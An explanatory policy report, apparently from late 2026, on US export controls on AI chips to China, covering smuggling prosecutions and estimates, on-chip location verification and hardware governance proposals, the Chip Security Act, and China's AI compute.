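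Operators may worry more about whether their past services were legal. Morrison Foerster writes that BIS made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely. Garekar states flatly that such services were legal until the rule came out, and the 2009 and 2014 opinions support that view, at least where no chip went to a Chinese-owned buyer and there was no military use. An operator that relied on BIS's advice would have a strong defense, but it also has to apply to BIS for a license by February.

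The rule leaves one large gap because it applies to exports and transfers abroad, not to chips delivered to a data center in, say, California. A Chinese company can therefore still rent American chips in the United States. The 2024 know-your-customer proposal would have required the provider to verify that company's identity.

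## How many chips were smuggled, and how do we know?

Smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China by the end of 2025, although prosecutors have proved only a small part of this in court. Smuggling here means sending controlled chips into China without the required US license. It does not include renting chips abroad.

The trade seems to have started small. In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle until BIS restricted the A800 and H800 that month. In April 2025, BIS began requiring licenses for the H20 too. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) attributes part of the later growth in smuggling to these tighter rules, which closed legal ways around the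 controls and shifted some of the demand to smuggled chips.

### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

Court documents are the most reliable evidence about individual shipments, but an indictment is only an accusation, and prosecutors can charge only the schemes they discover. These are the largest US cases of 2025 and 2026:

| Defendants | Goods | Route | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
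| Wally Liaw, Steven Chang and Willy Sun | $2.5 billion of servers bought, at least $510 million of them allegedly diverted within weeks | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | Sun pleaded guilty, Liaw pleaded not guilty, Chang is at large |
| Greg Lui | More than $300 million of servers | Allegedly through Malaysia and Singapore | Charged in October 2026 |
| Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | From the United States | Pleaded guilty in October 2025 |

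The first case concerns servers from an American manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that Liaw, a co-founder of the manufacturer, and Chang, who managed its Taiwan office, had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer shipped them through Taiwan, and the buyer allegedly repackaged them and sent them to China.

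The $2.5 billion is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought. Prosecutors gave a figure for the diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, though they allege that most of the other servers also went to China. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun, a broker, admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which cut ties with all three men. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that Sun must testify if prosecutors ask, and that Liaw is due in court in May 2027.

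Hsu's case is much smaller but more certain. The Justice Department announced that he and his Texas company had admitted smuggling and unlawful exports between October 2024 and May 2025. Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s from this case as having reached China. At a news conference covered by the Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025), the US attorney called it the first conviction for diverting AI technology and said that more than $50 million of the money involved came from companies and people with ties to China. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) describes charges against two more businessmen in the same operation.

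Prosecutors accuse Lui, a California company owner, of using false paperwork and shipping goods through third countries (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) identifies those countries as Malaysia and Singapore. Exports to either country did not require a license at the time, so the papers looked valid when the goods left the United States.

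Other cases are smaller. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* covers four people charged in Florida, and its *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to send millions of dollars' worth of chips through Thailand. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. Singapore arrested three people in 2025 over server sales worth $390 million.

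### Sellers' claims and customs figures

Journalists and researchers have also looked at what is for sale in China. Selling these chips there is legal, so dealers advertise fairly openly. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. When sellers stated their stock, it averaged about 1,200 GPUs for server listings and 400 for listings of individual cards. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since dealers can easily advertise chips that they don't have or that another dealer is also offering.

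Sales contracts are better evidence. *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott, 2025) used dozens of them, along with company filings and interviews, and found that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips had reached China in three months of 2025. The most popular was the B200, a newer and faster chip than the H100. Adding this figure to the $510 million of alleged diversions in the Super Micro case could count some servers twice, because the periods overlap.

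Customs records can show signs of smuggling even when no smuggler has been identified. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the $3.2 billion gap, because exporters have good reason to hide the servers' destination from Malaysian customs, but importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods in transit, and not every server contains AI chips.

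A surge in trade is even weaker evidence of smuggling. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, compared with $3.4 million two years earlier. But Malaysia was building data centers for domestic and foreign customers at the time, and buyers were hurrying to get chips before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, examined six months of government records and counted only chips named in them. The group considers its count almost certainly too low.

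### The Megaspeed investigation

The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed is the largest suspected source of smuggled chips not known to have led to criminal charges. Bloomberg reported that the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia cataloged the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. The other 50,000 may be in China, but they could also be in storage or at sites Nvidia did not visit.

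US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The next month Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a site and interviewed Alice Huang, Megaspeed's chief executive at the time. The government didn't disclose these steps until November 2026. According to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), the Justice Department was by then leading a criminal investigation.

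On November 23, 17 months after the inspection, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had occurred. A listing requires much less proof than a conviction, so this one adds little to what outsiders know about the missing chips.

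Megaspeed says it cooperated with inspections and takes export law seriously. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. The census could largely settle the matter if investigators can check the results. Singapore is continuing its own investigation, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

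### From known cases to a total

Any estimate of the total number of smuggled chips has to include undetected smuggling. CNAS and Epoch AI both use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain quantity and records the range of results.

CNAS modeled two ways of getting chips to China. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers and forward them. In the other, a working cloud company abroad buys large quantities directly from server makers and forwards some of them. CNAS based the number of such companies and the size of their orders on press reports where it could.

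Epoch AI made two estimates and blended them. The first starts with public allegations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for error, and then scales the result up for undetected cases. Suppose that 130,000 of these really reached China:

130,000 ÷ 0.25 detected = 520,000

130,000 ÷ 0.10 detected = 1,300,000

130,000 ÷ 0.80 detected ≈ 160,000

Epoch AI treats all three detection rates as plausible and uses about 25% as its median, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud have found similar rates. Nobody has measured the rate for chip smuggling, which is the main reason the range is so wide.

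Epoch AI's second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumes between 38 and 150 dealers, who mostly sell between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median is 530,000 H100-equivalents for the estimate based on allegations and 700,000 for the estimate based on dealers.

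| Estimate | Period | Median | Range | Share of Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, June 2025 | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand | 10% of training compute added that year (1–40%) |
| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | About 17% of the total, rented compute included |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | About a third of the total |

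CNAS's median estimate of the smuggled share is lower, at 6%, for the compute China added in 2024 to run models. The H20s that China bought legally were well suited to that work.

The shares in the table are also percentages of different totals. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, so its range for smuggled chips is about 19% to 57% of the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives Zakaria's total as about 2.7 million, including Western cloud services. Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips would be about a quarter of that.

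The estimates are not fully independent, so their similarity is weaker evidence that they are accurate. Zakaria projected forward from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took many of its assumptions about dealers from CNAS. Two alleged cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, also account for almost 90% of Epoch AI's count. If Megaspeed's census showed that all the missing chips were outside China, the count would fall from 282,000 to about 171,000.

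The evidence that smuggling grew is fairly strong. Epoch AI's median estimates are 169,000 chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025, compared with CNAS's guess of a few thousand at most for 2023. Closer attention from reporters and prosecutors may explain some of the increase, but the increase is probably too large for that to be the only cause.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has maintained that "there is no evidence of chip diversion." Tom's Hardware contrasted that claim with the black market in China, and Hsu's guilty plea makes it untenable. *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist* (Choudhury, 2026) reports that after the Super Micro indictment, Nvidia called "strict compliance" a priority and said it was working with customers and the government. In November 2026, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to both the chief executive and the board.

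Diversion that is small for Nvidia can still be large for BIS, because the controls concern China. Prosecutors have proved little of the alleged total, and even Epoch AI's median estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI compute, but the same chips could be a third of China's supply. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect, because they underestimate how many methods smugglers use and combine.

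### Why checks after a sale catch so little

BIS made 1,509 checks on foreign buyers in 2023, or about four a day, for all the goods it controls worldwide. It also had no complete list of chip owners to check. Until November 2026, most sales to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand required no license, so BIS often had no application identifying the buyer. CNAS recommended that sellers notify BIS of exports and later changes of ownership, which would have provided much of the missing information.

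American inspectors also depend on the cooperation of host governments, which may not want to investigate closely if they earn money from data centers. Officials from Singapore took part in the Megaspeed inspection, and Fortune (2025) reported that the US government had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. Malaysia's trade minister responded by setting up a task force.

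Even on-site inspections can fail. In August 2025, the server maker's compliance staff recorded 2,107 servers at the Southeast Asian buyer's premises. Prosecutors allege that the staff had counted non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. They also allege that some of the replicas were presented again at a Commerce Department inspection that December. Counting servers reveals little about whether they contain working chips, and a buyer can move genuine chips after the inspection.

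The controls also do not cover sales within the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation of Chinese-owned companies in the US that bought advanced chips. Some later leased or sold the chips to companies in Southeast Asia.

CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. It proposed rewards for whistleblowers and software that lets owners prove where their chips are. CSIS proposed certifying distributors and requiring them to use approved shipping companies, to make chips harder to divert between seller and buyer.

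### Chips made under a false description

Besides smuggling Nvidia chips, a Chinese company can get restricted chips by having a foreign factory make chips it designed and misstating what they can do. By 2025 US officials were investigating TSMC over chips it had made that ended up with Huawei. CNAS counts those chips separately from smuggled ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why the 2023 check for factories, based on 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, was not enough. Some chips with fewer transistors still exceed the performance limits. A customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Contracts could also prevent a factory from examining the design file that might reveal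 the chip's purpose.

BIS therefore shifted the burden of proof to factories and packaging companies. Since January 31, 2025, they have needed a license to send certain advanced logic chips anywhere in the world, unless BIS has approved the chip's designer or packaging company, or the designer meets other criteria in the rule. The new checks use the manufacturing generation, which the factory knows, and the number of transistors, which the factory can confirm with the packaging company. The rule also improved reporting on newer customers, whom BIS considered more likely to divert chips.

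BIS acknowledged in the rule that its controls "have not entirely prevented the diversion" of advanced chips to China. But the new checks apply when a chip is made and packaged, so they don't address Nvidia chips that a buyer forwards to China after an apparently lawful sale. Every case in Epoch AI's count is of this kind.

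## Can chips be built to enforce the rules themselves?

Recent AI chips can help show which country they are in, but nobody has yet built one that reliably proves how its owner trained a model. Both tasks call for on-chip mechanisms, which are features of a chip or its firmware (its built-in basic software) that report or limit where or how the owner uses the chip. Lawmakers took an interest in these mechanisms because inspections had caught so little smuggling. In the Super Micro case, the buyer allegedly fooled visitors with non-working replicas of servers. Even a correctly labeled replica can't produce a digital signature that only the real chip can make.

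### From research papers to Congress

The early proposals were mainly about AI training. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model, described how inspectors might check whether a developer was obeying rules on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Governments would also track chips so that nobody could build up a large hidden supply.

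When BIS asked for comments on its new chip rule in October 2023, it included a narrower question about technical ways to stop buyers from combining large numbers of 3A090 chips to train powerful dual-use models. BIS did not require any such feature, and a chip that had one still needed a license.

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a CNAS report, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers connected the research on training with export controls. They argued that commercial chips already had much of the necessary security technology, though manufacturers would have to strengthen it against determined attackers. If chips could reliably report on themselves, the government might be able to replace some broad bans with conditions on particular uses.

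Smuggling gave politicians a simpler reason to act. According to ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, smugglers rely on sellers having no technical way to check whether a chip ends up at its declared destination. GeoComply has an interest in this claim because it sells location-checking technology, but the court cases support the claim.

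The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on March 26, 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the indictment of a Super Micro co-founder a week earlier had made the effort more urgent.

### Measuring location by delay

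To check a chip's location, a server at a known address sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and the signature shows which chip replied. The time limits how far away the chip can be, since light covers only about 200,000 kilometers a second in optical fiber. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds:

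200,000 km/s × 0.010 s = 2,000 km there and back

2,000 km ÷ 2 = 1,000 km at most

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be in Malaysia. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a 10-millisecond reply rules it out. (Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 kilometers a second. A cautious verifier would therefore set the limit at 1,500 kilometers, which still excludes Shenzhen.)

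A slow reply proves much less. Cables take indirect routes, equipment along the way takes time to pass the signal on, and an owner can deliberately add delay. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance. A chip in Singapore with a bad connection might take 40 milliseconds to reply, and so might a chip in Shenzhen. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is where it should be but can't locate a missing one.

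Near a border, the server has to be close to the chip. A 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi would not rule out China, which is less than 200 kilometers away. Using several servers helps, since the chip must lie within range of all of them. CSET puts the accuracy of these checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That corresponds to a timing error of about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to distinguish neighboring data centers.

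Delay-based checks are the most ready of the mechanisms because the chip needs only a protected key, suitable firmware and a network connection. Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have already demonstrated them on Nvidia's H100.

Location checks are useful even though a smuggler can disconnect the chip, because the seller then knows which chips have stopped responding. Regular checks could have given investigators a list of Megaspeed's missing chips much earlier. Inspectors would still have to visit sites, because some unresponsive chips would be broken or in secure facilities without an internet connection.

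False replies are a more serious danger. Well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted place, so the secret key needs strong protection. Even an accurate reply doesn't identify who is using the chip, so a Chinese company renting H100s in Malaysia would pass every location check.

### Limiting and recording use

Other mechanisms would control or document what a chip does, wherever it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 of them on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative." The mechanisms that would reveal or control the most about AI training are among the least developed.

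| Mechanism | What it would do | What it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring license | Stop a chip whose owner cannot renew its permission | A counter that the owner cannot reset, and circuits that check signatures | Needs research |
| Cluster limit | Prevent fast connections outside a fixed group of chips | Links that work only with approved partners | Research proposal |
| Usage record | Show how much computing a chip has done | Protected counters | Ordinary counters exist; protected ones need research |
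| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantee | Prove or enforce many different rules | A second processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure | Needs research |

An expiring license is a signed file that lets one particular chip perform a set number of operations. The chip counts down as it works and stops at zero unless its owner installs a new license. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would use up a license for 10²¹ operations in about 29 days. Without a new license, a smuggled chip would then stop working, even if nobody found it. Licensed chips would not need an internet connection, because their owners could load the file by hand.

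One design by the researcher James Petrie spreads the license check over 10,000 small blocks on a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up at most 400 million of the H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. An attacker would have to defeat many of the blocks, but each is physically exposed, with no protective barrier around them all. The design also has a political drawback, because whoever issues the licenses can shut down a customer's data center by refusing to renew them.

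A cluster limit is the mechanism BIS asked about in 2023. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) proposed a version in which chips exchange data at high speed only with others in a fixed group. A group of 256 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed would take about 31 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The owner could still use many such groups to run finished models, most of which need far fewer than 256 chips. That would have suited BIS in 2023, but it suits the November 2026 rule less well because that rule is also meant to restrict running models. Developers are also getting better at training over slow connections, a trend Ansari lists among the threats to compute-based rules.

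Usage records come closest to what the training threshold in Executive Order 14110 needed. H100s already have counters for operations, memory use, power and traffic over their links, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults. Firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat. They might be adequate for a cooperative cloud company.

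Cloud companies can also supply records without any change to the chips. Their billing systems already log which chips a customer used and for how long. In research that Ansari cites, software identified AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested how well the software works when a customer disguises the training as something else.

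Even a perfect count of operations would not be enough to identify a very large training run. If 20,000 chips each report 5 × 10²¹ operations, the total is 10²⁶, but that could come from one very large run, ten smaller ones or a year of answering customers' questions. A regulator would also need to know which chips worked together, and on what.

### Flexible guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most ambitious proposal. A second chip, the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and monitor all instructions and data passing between them. Because it would run software, its operators could update the rules without replacing the hardware. It could report its location, count operations, require a license or block a forbidden connection. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both chips and disable them if someone broke in.

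Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examined how rival countries might come to trust such a device, in a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. They suggest checking samples from the factory. If inspectors thoroughly test one device in 1,000, the chance of catching at least one of *n* compromised devices is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

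For a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, this comes to 63%. For 100 it is about 10%, and for a single device 0.1%. Secretly training a large model would take many compromised chips, but as Aarne and Petrie point out, one may be enough to extract a finished model from a protected system. They therefore propose several other layers of defense, including cameras and foreign staff in the factories, and sealed packaging for shipments.

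Putting all the security in one place makes it easier to protect from physical attack but creates a single point of failure. No published research has settled how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip.

The CNAS researchers estimated that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop full on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If companies started in January 2027, they would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari warns that the opportunity could be lost in the meantime, because a requirement imposed on today's few leading chipmakers will cover less of the supply as other manufacturers catch up.

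Perfect protection is unrealistic for any of these designs because the owner has physical possession of the chip for years. Ansari argues instead for tamper evidence, like the seals that international nuclear inspectors put on equipment. A government can still open a sealed container, but inspectors will notice the broken seal. This works only if inspectors can return and someone is prepared to act on what they find.

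### Nvidia's objections and its own tracking software

Nvidia publicly opposed building controls into chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." A back door is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone other than the owner shut it down. Reber argued that either would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. Researchers found serious flaws in it.

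The argument is strong against expiring licenses, which would let an outsider switch off a chip, but weaker against a location check, which needs only a signed reply. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, answers Nvidia by claiming that the bill explicitly forbids back doors and kill switches. The clause it quotes states only that the act does not require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, such as kill switches or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside an approved area). It would not prevent a manufacturer from adding such a mechanism voluntarily.

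The industry also questioned whether tracking would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

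Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account. Nvidia introduced the product in 2025 and made it generally available for free in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). Nvidia originally marketed it as a convenient way for customers to see where their GPUs are and whether they are working properly. It can also estimate location from signal delay and data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

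On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Reber had distinguished hidden controls from optional software that the user controls, like the feature that finds a lost phone, but Fleet Intelligence will no longer be optional for these customers.

The software has gaps. It covers just over 100,000 GPUs, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia supports its signed reports only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, so they do not help with older H100s and H200s, the chips in the Hsu smuggling case. Nvidia also has not given a starting date or explained what will happen to operators that refuse.

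Nvidia made the announcement under considerable pressure. Its board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive a week earlier, 11 days after reportedly forcing him to resign. On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia had previously maintained there was no evidence of diversion.

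### China's questions about back doors

China objected to chip tracking before Congress had required any. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20 chip. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claims by American experts that Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and the regulator published no technical evidence that the H20 had one.

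The accusation was convenient for a government that wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, but the suspicion behind it is not absurd. Aarne and Petrie cite long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Such weaknesses would be hard to find in a finished design, and probably harder to find in physical protections, where the science is less mature. A Chinese buyer told that a chip only reports its location would struggle to confirm that it does nothing else.

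Open designs would help. Fleet Intelligence is open source, so customers can read its code, although that doesn't let them examine the chip underneath. Aarne and Petrie consider having rival blocs of countries each build their own guarantee processor for flexHEGs. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Neither bloc could exploit a back door in its own processor, although both would still have to trust the enclosure. Purely as an illustration, Aarne and Petrie suggest that security features might raise a chip's cost by 10% under this scheme, compared with 5% for a single design.

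The Chip Security Act, an American requirement for American exports, includes no such arrangement. By July 2026 Beijing was denouncing the act and two other chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Customers in other countries also have reason to care about privacy. A data center's location is usually not very secret, but data on a server's activity could reveal how busy it is or when its owner expands. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that checks based on signal delay protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That is plausible if the server records only the chip's identity and response time, but Fleet Intelligence collects more. Nvidia has told customers that they can use it to prove locations in BIS audits, but has not said whether BIS will get the data at other times.

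The main benefit of location checks for honest buyers is that BIS might let them have more chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without the checks, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers toward Chinese suppliers, and generous approvals, which help smugglers. An executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a base in Malaysia, complained that the November remote-access rule risked "vilifying an entire region," but said his company would gladly adopt Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). BIS has not promised faster approvals in return.

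### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify where advanced chips are and chipmakers to report signs of diversion, and it would have the Commerce Department study further security measures, according to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion article supporting the bill. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* describes a Senate version under which chips would need built-in location verification 180 days after the act became law. If the president signed it at the end of December 2026, the requirement would take effect in late June 2027. That is too little time to develop a new security processor, so the requirement would have to rely on features that chips already have.

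The bill may not require anything in the chip. The draft that Newsroom America described in November allowed checks through facility inspections, company statements, or signals from the chips. Inspections and statements are cheaper, but smugglers have allegedly defeated them with replica servers and false paperwork. If Congress keeps all three options, the bill's effect will depend on whether the Commerce Department requires signals for buyers in high-risk countries.

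*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, July 2026) reported that the Chip Security Act would go into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Two related bills would go with it, one restricting chip sales and the other restricting chipmaking equipment.

On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported the next day that his approval was the last the sponsors needed to include the three bills. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, but Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

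At the hearing that day, Scott complained about smuggling, middlemen in third countries and remote access to chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location checks could help with the smuggling and the middlemen, but they would not stop remote access, because the rented chips are where their owners said they would be. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, described the purpose of the checks more precisely when she said that exported chips should be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to."

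### Checking a border and checking a training run

A regulator enforcing a border can tolerate a fair amount of error, because it only has to find out whether particular exported chips are in roughly the right place. A location system that detects only half of the diverted chips still makes smuggling riskier and helps inspectors decide which buyers to investigate.

Checking how a developer trains its models is much harder, even in the United States. Executive Order 14110 relied on figures reported by developers, as the European Union's threshold does. Ansari found that neither jurisdiction had an independent technical way to verify them. To do so, a regulator would have to know about nearly all of a developer's chips, including those that were never exported, and determine which of them were used to train the same model.

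Under Shavit's proposal, the developer keeps a detailed record of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the weights at various stages. Inspectors pick chips at random and compare the fingerprints stored on them with that record. They also repeat short stretches of the training to check that the recorded data and settings produce the recorded weights. A developer that hid a run would have to explain fingerprints that don't match any run it had declared.

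Random checks can be quite efficient. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips uses 1,000 of them for a secret run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, and a chip from the secret run always gives itself away, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But this works only if the inspectors' list includes all the company's chips. If the secret run uses 1,000 smuggled chips that are not on the list, the chance of detecting it is zero. Knowing where chips are is therefore a first step toward verifying training, and several proposed AI treaties assume that governments will be able to do both. Even matching fingerprints would show only that the developer had described its training accurately. Someone would still have to judge whether the resulting model was dangerous.

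The Chip Security Act addresses this harder problem only by ordering a study. In the version PolicyRisk summarizes, the Commerce and Defense Departments would have a year to assess further mechanisms, including protection against tampering and ways to verify what a chip is running. Commerce would then have two more years to require any it found appropriate. If the bill became law in December 2026, that deadline would fall at the end of 2029, which is within the CNAS researchers' estimate for development but not for widespread use.

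## Did the controls slow Chinese AI?

Chinese companies have far less computing power than their American rivals, and the controls are a large part of the reason. But the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the American ones. Whether the policy worked therefore depends on its aim, and its supporters have had at least four in mind:

- denying chips, which depends on how many restricted chips Chinese companies can get
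- widening the gap in compute, which depends on the total that each country's companies can use
- delaying models, which depends on how long China takes to match an American model
- limiting military use, which depends on what China's armed forces can do with AI

If the aim was to keep every restricted chip from Chinese companies, the controls failed, since those companies got several hundred thousand through smugglers and rented others abroad.

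BIS gave military use as the reason for the controls in 2022, but there is no good public measure of that use. A national chip shortage might not affect the military if it gets priority access. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One percent of them, or 19,000, would be nearly enough to perform 10²⁶ operations in five months.

### The gap in compute

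China had 788 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s of AI compute in June 2025, according to figures released at a Chinese industry conference and cited in *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). At 16-bit precision, that equals about 800,000 H100s. Tao also cites Epoch AI estimates that gave the United States about 70% of the world's AI compute and China 15%. Epoch AI's later work on smuggling implies a Chinese share of about 9%.

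Chinese companies also rent chips in overseas data centers, which supply about 30% of their AI compute, according to an estimate by a Hutong Research analyst cited in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). The Institute for Progress projected that these rented chips would amount to about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If both figures are right, Chinese companies will have the use of about 3.3 million H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia alone will ship about 23 million in 2026.

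The gap is even larger between individual sites. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study by Epoch AI, estimates the computing power of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China. The researchers counted the cooling units in satellite images, estimated how much heat these could remove, and from that worked out how much power the servers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings. The result was about 113,000 working chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 36,000 to 141,000.

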